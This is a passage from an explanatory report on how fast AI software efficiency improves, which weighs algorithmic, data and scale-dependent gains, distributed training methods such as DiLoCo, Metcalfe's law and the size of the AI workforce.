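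Whitfill also simulated the problem, using the real dataset sizes and dates but setting the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The method estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation between data and algorithm quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much Whitfill assumed laboratories differ, but they show that even a moderate correlation can badly distort the result. Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, called the criticism potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

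Mertens and colleagues partly answer it by estimating a separate level of efficiency for each of ten major developers. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, while DeepSeek got only 2.3 times as much. Even after allowing for these differences, the shared 7.5-fold improvement works out at about 3.5× a year, far above 13%.

However, their method doesn't account for differences between models from the same developer, which were also large. Models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. If developers give their more promising models more or less compute than their other models, the bias remains. Whitfill recommends running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or looking for cases where something outside a laboratory's control changed its compute but not its algorithms.

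### Distillation, tuning to benchmarks and post-training

Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT model with about 3% of the training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so this looks like a thirtyfold gain in software efficiency. Distillation does save compute for a developer who is catching up, but only if someone has already trained the larger model, and it doesn't help anyone train a more capable model than existing ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues left known distilled models out of their main estimate. Including them lowered the estimate only from 6× to about 5×, although developers often don't disclose which models they have distilled.

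Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which can make scores rise faster than performance on other work. This would make every estimate based on benchmarks too high. Anson Ho thinks the effect is fairly small, because models carry over some of what they learn to new tasks, but has no way to measure it.

The lack of data on post-training could make estimates too low or too high. The 2024 study excludes post-training, so it misses gains such as those from reasoning models. Ho lists one estimate that these models improved results on some science and mathematics benchmarks as much as a roughly tenfold increase in training compute would. Later studies include some of these gains because they test finished models. But developers publish little about how much compute they use for post-training, and any that researchers leave out makes the software look better than it is.

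The two figures may also differ partly because software progress sped up. The 2024 study covers 2012 to 2023 and Scher covers 2023 to 2025, but their methods differ too much for a comparison of the figures to show whether it did.

### How much the uncertainty matters

There is reasonably good evidence that AI software improves severalfold each year, since different methods and measures of capability support this. The evidence for any particular number is much weaker. It is weakest for the most advanced models, where it matters most to forecasts of superhuman machine intelligence.

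How much this matters depends on what happens to compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. Take the earlier made-up example, in which a superhuman machine needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best model. If software and compute multiply, and compute keeps growing at 5× a year, the wait would be:

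| Software progress | Compute grows 5× a year | Compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| 2× a year | 3.0 years | 10 years |
| 3× a year | 2.6 years | 6.3 years |
| 10× a year | 1.8 years | 3.0 years |
| 50× a year | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

Moving from one end of Anson Ho's interval to the other changes the date by less than two years while compute is growing this fast, but would change it by about eight years if compute stopped growing. The right-hand column also assumes that software would keep improving at the same rate without larger training runs, which may well be wrong.

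Ho's best guess is that AI software becomes 10× as efficient each year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's software would be about a million times as efficient as that of GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. But the two models' designs are not that different, so Ho suspects that much of the gain came from better data and from methods that help more in larger training runs.

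## Do software gains come from new ideas, better data or larger training runs?

Anson Ho attributes much of the measured gain in software to methods that help more in larger training runs. If he is right, a few old ideas would keep producing gains as compute grows, so extra engineers would matter less than the headline rates suggest.

### When a better algorithm changes the slope

On a graph with logarithmic scales, a model's loss above the lowest possible level falls in a nearly straight line as training compute rises. Some software improvements shift this line sideways, so that a developer needs, say, half the compute at every scale to reach the same loss. Others, called scale-dependent innovations, make the line steeper, so the share of compute saved is small for small models and large for large ones.

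The main example is the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, which began in 2017. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one piece at a time and keeps a running memory. A Transformer, the design behind most current language models, compares the pieces of a passage with one another directly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, compares small models of both kinds trained on the same web text. An LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as much to match one trained with about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

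A revised version of the paper gives these fitted curves, where F is training compute:

Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 · F^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 · F^(−0.067)

The exponents are the slopes of the two lines. Ten times the compute removes about 19% of a Transformer's loss above the floor of 1.9, but only about 14% of an LSTM's. For the LSTM to match the Transformer's loss, its compute has to grow as the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39, so every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute makes its compute advantage about 2.4 times larger.

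The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. Under Kaplan scaling, a rule from 2020, a developer with ten times the compute would use about 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as much data. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that both should grow at about the same rate, so the same developer would increase each roughly 3.2-fold. The two rules give similar results at around 10²⁰ FLOP, but at frontier scales a developer following the older rule needs nearly ten times as much compute to reach the same loss.

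Gundlach's team extended the curves to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, their figure for the 2025 frontier, and got a total gain over LSTMs of 21,400×. The switch to Transformers contributed 846×, the Chinchilla correction nearly 10×, and everything else they counted about 2.5×. Measured in doublings, the first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 91% of the gain.

This means a developer who adopted the Transformer in 2017 and invented nothing afterwards would still have seemed to make rapid software progress just by training larger models. The paper illustrates this with a series of increasingly large Transformers of the same design, whose efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but not at all when measured against standard Transformers.

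### How far to trust the extrapolation

The experiments used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷. In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho objects that reaching 10²³ means extrapolating by a factor of about 100,000. The slopes could change over that range.

The revised paper puts the total gain by 2023 at 3,360×, down from 6,930× in an earlier version. Even a moderate error in the slopes would change this estimate a lot. If the gap between the two slopes were 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still matched the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total could be as low as 485× or as high as 35,860×.

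Tuning could cause such an error. Researchers have spent years working out how to scale up Transformers, and the slope Gundlach's team found for them is close to other published estimates. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close part of the gap. Earlier evidence on whether architecture changes the slope is mixed. The paper cites a 2021 study of speech models in which Transformers also had the steeper slope, and translation work that found little difference between architectures.

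The paper may also underestimate scale dependence. It assigns a flat 2× gain to mixture-of-experts, a design in which each piece of text passes through only a small part of the model. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models and found that the gain from this design rises with compute, passing 7× at 10²² FLOP for their best configuration. They tested this prediction with a model that uses 0.85 billion parameters at a time. It matched an ordinary model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens, at less than a seventh of the compute. The gain from this more recent idea therefore also grows with scale, which makes it harder to credit all the gains to the Transformer and Chinchilla.

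Mertens and colleagues reached a compatible result by comparing the best-scoring model from the start of their data, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, with the best from the end, GPT-4.5. Training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold between the two, and that alone could account for the whole improvement in MMLU-Pro scores. Both models were Transformers, so the comparison would count the growing advantage of Transformers over LSTMs as a benefit of compute rather than software progress.

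Scale-dependent changes therefore probably produced much of the measured gain, but nobody knows their contribution to within a factor of ten.

### Progress at a fixed scale

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses estimates from Gundlach's team to estimate how much engineers achieve without larger training runs. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the total gain over LSTMs is 155× rather than 21,400×, and efficiency doubles about every 13 months rather than every 7. Nearly all of this slower progress comes from the single switch to Transformers.

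Gundlach later tried a different method in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, using records from a public competition called the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants train a model with 124 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, until it reaches a set loss on a set collection of text. They all use the same eight chips, and the fastest run wins. The records show a total gain of roughly 30×. The competition began in 2024, but its starting point was a GPT-2-style model, so Gundlach spread the gain over the seven years from 2019, which gives about 1.6× a year at fixed data and model size.

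That is very close to the 1.58× a year that Gundlach calculates from the earlier paper at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the agreement is partly luck. The 1.58× spreads the 155× gain over 11 years and includes the switch to Transformers, which happened before the period the speedrun covers. For 2019 to 2023, which both cover, the paper's experiments imply a gain of 2.85× and the speedrun implies 6.77×. Gundlach suspects that contestants over-optimised for the competition and that some of their tricks would not work on larger models, though the experiments may also have missed some real innovations.

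Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives an even lower figure. He guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer itself, have added up to less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. He relies heavily on the work of Gundlach's team, so his estimate isn't independent confirmation, and he says he is "not remotely an expert" on the topic.

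Byrnes's most useful contribution is to separate kinds of progress that a single rate mixes together. Nanochat, a small open-source model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs about $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000, so the price has fallen roughly 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

- 6× from cheaper hardware
- 5× from better learning algorithms
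- 2.5× from optimisations for particular hardware
- 8× from better data

These are guesses that Byrnes chose to show that the story is consistent, but they illustrate an important difference. Optimisations can't deliver another 2.5× every seven years forever, because engineers cannot use more than 100% of a chip's capacity.

### The case for data

The experiments at MIT and the speedrun both hold the dataset fixed, so they don't measure gains from better data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argues that most of the gains have come from better data.

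Millidge compares Meta's Llama 2 with Qwen3, a later model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Their architecture and training set-up are almost identical, yet Qwen3 is far more capable. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from huge amounts of synthetic data (text written by AI models), including mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions similar to those on benchmarks.

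Developers also buy data. Millidge puts the revenue of two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each, mostly from large AI laboratories. The companies use this money to pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers. Developers also need training environments, such as copies of shopping websites where a model can practise tasks by trial and error. Millidge compares this approach to the expert systems of the 1980s and sees the need for so much hand-made material as a reason to expect human-level AI slightly later.

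High spending on data shows that laboratories value it, but not how much capability the money buys. Distillation also supports the case for data, but it mainly helps developers who are catching up. Still, Anson Ho thinks data better explains recent progress, because models kept improving in the year before his February 2026 essay without much growth in training compute. Gains from scale-dependent algorithms would have required that growth.

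Millidge admitted having no detailed evidence and proposed training old and new model designs on old and new datasets, using the same compute. Dwarkesh Patel's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a small version of this experiment. It combined one published model design and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, and tested the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Efficiency rose 12-fold from better data and 3.7-fold from better model designs.

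If those gains multiplied, the newest design trained on the newest data would be 44 times as efficient as the oldest pair. Measured together, they improved efficiency by only 1.57× a year, or about 15× in total. Gundlach's team found a similar gap when it tested four algorithmic improvements to the Transformer. Their separate gains multiply to 3.43×, but together they made the model only 1.33× as efficient. Multiplying separately measured gains can greatly overstate progress.

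The advantage from better data may also shrink in larger runs. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of it. Models trained with little compute did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample if they were trained on it for long enough. Junk text seems to take up capacity in small models, while large ones can still learn from the useful text around it.

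For a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, they predict that leaving the data unfiltered could become the best policy at around 10³⁰ FLOP, at least a thousand times more than today's largest training runs use. Well before that point, developers may do better with looser filters. According to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), the best policy shifts from keeping the top 3% of documents in small runs to keeping the top 10% or 30% at 10²³ FLOP, depending on the collection.

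Gundlach is also cautious about crediting data quality. Modern reproductions of the smallest GPT-2 match the original's score on one benchmark with about a tenth of the training text. But OpenAI probably made many passes over a small dataset and didn't yet know the best ratio of data to parameters. Gundlach guesses that better text accounts for only a 2× to 4× improvement, and that the rest came from using text more sensibly.

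| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Algorithms, with compute growing | 2.2× |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Algorithms, at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.6× |
| Gundlach | Speedrun, fixed data and model size | 1.6× |
| Gundlach | Speedrun plus a rough allowance for data | 2.2× |
| Byrnes | Learning algorithms since 2018, without the Transformer | 1.3× |
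| Patel | Model designs only, up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.2× |
| Patel | Data only, up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.5× |
| Patel | Both together, up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.6× |

These rates are much lower than the 3× to 10× a year in the best-known estimates. At 1.6× a year, a thousandfold gain in software efficiency would take about 15 years with no growth in compute, compared with about 6 years at 3×. But the lower rates come from small models and mostly leave out post-training, which has produced many of the largest recent improvements. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the method behind reasoning models, probably depends on scale too, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes. Nobody has measured how the benefit of this method changes with compute.

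### How much compute new ideas need

An idea that helps only in large training runs might still take little compute to develop. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used in the experiments that the original paper reported.

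About half of the innovations would have been possible if regulators had limited each project either to the compute used to train GPT-2 or to eight H100 chips. The experiments for the original Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight older chips. The Chinchilla study took about 10²³ FLOP, so the GPT-2 cap would have ruled it out. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, that amount grew about 2.5× a year.

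These totals understate what the research took because they leave out failed experiments, most of the later work to confirm that an idea works at scale, and the earlier research that idea built on. Barnett also counts every innovation equally, so half of the innovations could have provided much more or much less than half of the benefit. On the other hand, researchers under a compute cap would probably have used their compute more carefully.

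The Transformer shows that a small team with little compute can find an extremely valuable idea. But more compute makes such ideas easier to notice. Forethought argues that if nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly at today's scales that researchers could hardly miss it. If that's right, a larger workforce in 2017 might have found the idea a little sooner, but researchers would have found it eventually as compute grew.

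If data is the main source of progress, engineers matter more, because collecting, cleaning and testing data is largely engineering work and can raise capability without a larger training run. However, most of the datasets in Patel's experiment were different selections from Common Crawl, and engineers can improve a fixed collection of text only so much. Further gains would have to come from new sources, synthetic data or training environments.

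Measures of software efficiency also miss a lot of what engineers do. In Byrnes's example, a company buys more chips but then uses only 40% of their capacity, down from 60%, because the chips spend longer waiting for one another. Its engineers get the figure back up to 60%, which makes the system 1.5 times as productive, but from outside the company appears only to have bought more compute. Nine of Barnett's 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop, and six of those nine were ways to spread training across many chips or fit larger models into their memory. One of them needed hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s to test.

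## What does connecting more computers add?

Networks could speed progress toward a superhuman machine in two ways. Engineers can wire many chips together so that they act as one computer, which directly increases the compute available to train a single model. The internet supplies text to train on and lets engineers share papers, code and finished models, but it doesn't directly increase training compute.

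Training compute counts the operations in a training run wherever the chips are, so the network shouldn't be counted as a separate gain. If a developer joins two equally large data centres for one run, training compute at most doubles. In the earlier made-up example, that is one of the ten doublings needed to reach a superhuman machine. A good network gets the developer close to this maximum by keeping expensive chips from sitting idle.

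### How one model trains on many chips

Training happens in steps. At each step, the model processes a batch of text, and the chips calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's loss. The result, one number per parameter, is the gradient. A rule called an optimiser uses the gradient to adjust the parameters slightly. The steps have to happen in order because each one starts from the parameter values the previous one produced. Within each step, the model's layers also have to run in order, because each layer works on the output of the one before.

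Engineers therefore divide up the work inside a step. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, analyse the main ways to do this:

- **Data parallelism:** Each group of chips has a copy of the whole model and processes a different part of the batch. The groups then average their gradients, and each has to receive up to two numbers for every parameter in the model.
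- **Tensor parallelism:** Several chips share each layer's parameters. Each chip gets only part of the layer's result, so the chips have to combine their results again and again within a single step. This needs very fast links.
- **Pipeline parallelism:** Each chip holds different layers and passes its output to the next chip. This needs little bandwidth, but the later chips have nothing to do until the earlier ones finish.

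Engineers reduce the waiting in a pipeline by cutting the batch into smaller pieces and sending them through one after another. With p stages and m pieces, the simplest schedule leaves each chip idle for (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m) of the time. With eight stages, each chip is idle 88% of the time for a single piece and 18% for 32 pieces. Newer schedules can remove nearly all of the idle time by filling the gaps with calculations that no other chip is waiting for.

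Large runs combine these methods. The developers of Falcon-180B, for example, split each layer among eight chips and used 512 such groups, or 4,096 chips in total. Mixture-of-experts models allow a fourth method, which puts different parts of a layer (the "experts") on different chips.

### Why extra chips eventually stop helping

If engineers divide the same step among more chips, each chip has less to calculate, but the data it exchanges doesn't shrink as quickly. At some point the exchange takes longer than the calculation. Moving data can also take longer than calculating inside a single chip. To run at full speed, an H100 needs to multiply tables of numbers with at least about 900 rows and columns, because its memory can't deliver smaller tables fast enough.

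Developers can buy more bandwidth, which is the amount of data a link carries per second. Latency, the delay before even a tiny message arrives, is harder to reduce. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds per matrix multiplication for unavoidable delays in the chip and the network. This hardly matters today, since one multiplication takes about a millisecond in a model like Falcon-180B, but it would matter if many more chips shared the work.

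Larger batches help, because they provide more work to divide and reduce the number of steps. But the gradient from a batch is only an estimate, and beyond a certain point a more precise estimate is barely more useful. One common approximation is:

progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + b_crit/b)

Here b is the batch size and b_crit is the critical batch size. When the two are equal, each step makes half the maximum progress. Doubling the batch size from there doubles the compute per step but increases the progress per step by only a third. The critical batch size rises as models improve, though researchers disagree about how quickly.

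### The largest feasible training run

Latency limits the size of a training run, however many chips are used. Suppose a model has 100 blocks of layers, a batch contains 4 million tokens and the run lasts three months. Each block needs two multiplications in each direction, and each multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, so a step takes at least 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds. The run can then fit in about 2.2 billion steps, which cover 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have 4.3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so the limit is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

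Efficiency would fall long before that. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations, H100s drop below 80% of their normal efficiency in runs of more than about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Special high-bandwidth links already available in 2024 could raise this threshold to around 10³⁰ FLOP. A run that size would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices, so developers might run out of money before reaching the threshold.

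These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100, because the limit depends on the square of the batch size. The main estimate assumes that the critical batch size grows as training compute raised to the power 1/6. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek reported an exponent of about 1/3, which would raise the efficient limit from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. The simulations also assume that chips never fail, which makes them too optimistic.

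Hardware has since come much closer to the lower limit. According to Epoch AI, the largest known data centre in November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, that many H100s could do about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, a quarter of the level at which efficiency should start to fall. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, enough for just over 10²⁸ FLOP. But most new spending now goes to a later generation of chips, for which the limit may be different.

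### A trillion parameters over a 10 Gbit/s link

Developers also have reason to spread training across several sites, because it is hard to get enough electricity for the largest runs in one place. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, report that these runs already needed well over 100 megawatts and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Links between sites are much slower than links within one, so developers usually give each site a full copy of the model and use data parallelism between them.

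Suppose the model has a trillion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers. One copy takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and takes 1,600 seconds to send at 10 Gbit/s. If a training step takes 20 seconds and the chips wait during each exchange, the results are:

| Sites exchange | Computing between exchanges | Sending | Share of time spent computing | Time for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
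| Every step | 20 seconds | 1,600 seconds | 1.2% | 20 years |
| Every 500 steps | 10,000 seconds | 1,600 seconds | 86% | 104 days |

With eight sites in a ring instead of two, each site sends 1.75 times as much data, so the share of time spent computing falls to 78% in the second case. Compressing the numbers to 4 bits cuts the sending time by three-quarters, and sites can also compute while they send.

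A faster link would help too. At 800 Gbit/s, sending the model would take 20 seconds, the same as a training step. Kryś and colleagues note that large companies could get much faster connections by using "dark fibre", unused optical cable already in the ground. Exchanging the model after every step might therefore be practical for a company with its own fibre, though it is far too slow over a 10 Gbit/s link.

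The table doesn't show how skipping 499 out of 500 exchanges affects the model's quality. The copies learn from different data and drift apart, so the combined model might be worse.

### How DiLoCo works

The best-known way to deal with this drift is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, set out the algorithm. With M sites that exchange every H steps, it goes like this:

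1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ, and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy for H steps in the usual way, without contacting the others. Site m ends up with parameters θ_m.
3. Each site calculates how much its copy has changed: Δ_m = θ − θ_m.
4. The sites average these differences to get Δ.
5. A second optimiser treats Δ as a gradient and uses it to update θ. This optimiser has momentum, meaning that it carries over part of its earlier updates.
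6. Every site replaces its copy with the new θ and returns to step 2.

If step 5 simply subtracted Δ from θ, the new model would be the average of the sites' models. Momentum gives much better results, but there is no complete theory of why the method works, and Δ is generally not the gradient of any function.

Charles and colleagues tested the method on models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with exchanges every 30 steps. They used the results to choose settings for models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters. The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was than with ordinary data parallelism on the same amount of text, where a lower loss is better.

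| Parameters | Two sites | Four sites | Eight sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | – |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

They also fitted a curve to the results for each number of sites, using only models up to 2.4 billion parameters:

ordinary data parallelism: loss = 18.1 · N^(−0.0953)

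DiLoCo with two sites: loss = 18.8 · N^(−0.0969)

DiLoCo with four sites: loss = 19.8 · N^(−0.0992)

The DiLoCo curves fall faster, which suggests that DiLoCo eventually becomes the better method, as it did with two sites. With four sites and 10 billion parameters, the curves predict a loss about 0.3% lower than ordinary training's, but the actual loss was 0.3% higher. The paper describes its scaling laws as accurate, but this evidence is convincing only for two sites.

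Still, these differences are small. By the first curve, a developer could offset a 0.3% higher loss with a model about 3% larger, which would take about 6% more compute because the training data has to grow too. But offsetting the 1.1% higher loss for eight sites at 2.4 billion parameters would take about 25% more compute.

DiLoCo may also ease the limit on batch size. In ordinary training, the best batch size grew with model size N as N^0.28, but with DiLoCo it grew as N^0.48 across two sites and N^0.51 across four. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's main assumption is equivalent to about N^0.33, and DeepSeek's result to about N^0.67. If the DiLoCo trend continues in much larger models, it would allow larger runs than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's main estimate suggests.

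Less frequent exchanges raised the loss somewhat, but less so in larger models. They also greatly reduce the bandwidth needed. In simulations of a 405-billion-parameter model, ordinary data parallelism needed 126 Gbit/s to keep chips computing half of the time, while DiLoCo with an exchange every 100 steps needed 2 Gbit/s. Keeping them computing 95% of the time took 324 and 34 Gbit/s, respectively.

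### Decoupled DiLoCo

In ordinary DiLoCo, every site still has to wait for the slowest one at each exchange, and a breakdown at one site can stop them all. Breakdowns are frequent in very large clusters. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a team at Google, describes a method that removes most of the waiting. Separate groups of chips, called learners, train continuously on their own data. A central program called the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors, keeps the shared model. It divides the model into 24 fragments and updates one per step, in rotation.

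The syncer can go ahead with results from only one learner, but it waits briefly for others when there is time. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more text since the last update. A learner that has been offline for a long time copies its parameters from a working learner and rejoins.

The team simulated 1.2 million chips with this failure rate. With eight learners, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful training, compared with 58% for a data-parallel system that could keep running without failed chips and 27% for one that could not. The announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares 88% with 27%, but 58% is the fairer baseline.

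The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners spread across four regions of the United States. Training ran about as fast as it did with all eight in one data centre. Ordinary data parallelism over the same distances was at least 10 to 20 times slower. Douillard puts the bandwidth at 2 to 5 Gbit/s, which existing connections between data centres can often provide.

The paper itself calls the speed comparison "somewhat contrived", because anyone planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth in advance. It also doesn't report how capable the 12-billion-parameter model was. The evidence on quality comes from smaller models, with these average benchmark scores:

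| Parameters | Text: ordinary | Text: Decoupled DiLoCo | Vision: ordinary | Vision: Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 52.3 | 51.6 | 44.1 | 43.3 |
| 5 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

With Decoupled DiLoCo, the text scores are about equal and the vision scores are slightly lower at every size. The vision gap may disappear with more training data, because a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 50 times as much data did better on both text and vision with Decoupled DiLoCo than without it. Adding learners can also reduce quality. In another test of a 2-billion-parameter model, going from eight learners to 16 lowered the average vision score from 37.6 to 33.6.

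In one experiment, training started with four learners and used 16 for half of the work. If that half goes four times as fast, the run should take 0.5 + 0.5/4, or 0.625 times as long as with four learners throughout. Decoupled DiLoCo took 0.62 times as long, with almost no change in quality. Ordinary data parallelism took 0.80 times as long, partly because it had to stop and copy the model whenever new chips joined.

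Other researchers are trying to reduce the remaining waiting. *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) lets sites keep training during an exchange without later applying out-of-date updates. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the sites' copies of the model agree only approximately, so a delay at one site does less harm. *LACCO* has results for models of up to half a billion parameters and *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* for models of up to about a billion, all far smaller than frontier models.

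### The largest runs so far

Kryś and colleagues distinguish between distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several sites, and decentralised training, in which many contributors provide computers and nobody is fully in charge.

Leading companies already distribute training across several data centres. OpenAI did so for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5, though the distances between the sites are not public. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives Gemini 2.5 Pro as another example, along with a reason to expect more distributed training. Training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and, if that trend continued, would last a full year by around 2029. Developers are unlikely to let them run much longer than that, so they would then need to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

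Decentralised runs are much smaller. The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with about 10 billion parameters, using chips on different continents that exchanged updates every 38 minutes. Nous Research's Consilience has 40 billion parameters. The largest such model cited in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* is Covenant-72B (2026), which Lidin and colleagues trained over the internet with contributors who did not have to trust one another.

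Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that the largest training runs over the internet used 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as Grok 4. The estimate doesn't include Covenant-72B. Frontier training compute is growing 5× a year, so these runs are more than four years behind. Better algorithms alone are unlikely to close the gap because, as Kryś and colleagues point out, large companies can use them too.

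### The internet, and Metcalfe's law

The internet's other contributions are harder to measure. It supplies most of the text that language models learn from, and it lets an engineer read a new paper or download a new model within hours of its release. Both probably speed up software progress, so estimates of that progress already include their effects. Networks can also connect finished AI systems into teams, which face many of the same coordination problems as teams of people.

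People who expect large gains from connecting computers sometimes cite Metcalfe's law, the claim that a network's value is proportional to the square of its number of users. A network of n users contains n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so doubling the users roughly quadruples the pairs.

In their 2005 paper *A refutation of Metcalfe's Law*, Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly object mainly that the law treats every possible connection as equally valuable, when most users will never contact one another. Suppose a user's second most valuable contact is worth half as much as the first, the third is worth a third as much, and so on. The value of the network to each user then grows as the logarithm of the number of users, n, and its total value grows as n · log n. Going from one million users to two million makes the network 2.1 times as valuable, compared with four times under Metcalfe's law.

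They also pointed out that if Metcalfe's law were true, two equally large networks could double their combined value by connecting to each other. Companies would then rarely refuse to connect their networks, but in practice they often resisted. Metcalfe later defended the law by showing that it fitted Facebook's revenue over about ten years.

Whichever formula is right, it describes a network's value to its users, not its intelligence. A telephone network can be extremely valuable without being able to solve any problems itself. In training, a thousand connected chips can do at most a thousand times as many operations as one, and capability seems to rise only with the logarithm of training compute. Each new connection between people is a possible benefit, but each exchange between chips during training takes time and bandwidth, so engineers work hard to reduce the number of exchanges.

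## How many people build AI, and how fast is the number growing?

The number of people building AI depends on who is counted. Hundreds of thousands of people publish AI research or models, while three of the leading laboratories had about 16,000 staff in total in 2025, only some of whom were researchers. These groups also grow at very different rates.

### Papers, authors and developers

The number of AI papers is the broadest measure with a long record. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* counts about 102,000 English-language AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, which is growth of about 9% a year, or a doubling every eight years. In 2024 the number grew by only 6.3%. Paper counts are a rough guide to the number of people working on AI, because the number of authors per paper can change and companies don't publish everything they find.

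The same survey includes the data company Zeki's count of people who have produced AI research, datasets or models. The 21 countries listed had about 523,000 such people in 2025, including 220,520 in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The count leaves out China, a serious gap because China publishes more AI papers than any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

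A wider group builds things with AI without necessarily advancing it. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, had about 5.6 million AI projects in 2025, up 24% in a year. Only 206,880 had at least ten "stars", which users give to projects they like, so most of the rest are probably personal experiments.

Counts of graduates and job titles are less useful. Official statistics usually group degrees under broad headings such as computer science, but many computer science graduates never work on AI models, and many physicists and mathematicians do. Someone with the title "AI engineer" might design new training methods or connect an existing chatbot to a shop's website.

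### Staff at the leading laboratories

*Trends in economic inputs to AI*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, collected headcounts mostly from market-research companies. It puts OpenAI at about 7,400 staff and growing 2× a year, Google DeepMind at 6,700 and growing 1.4×, and Anthropic at 2,300 and growing 2.4×. At those rates, their combined staff was growing about 1.8× a year.

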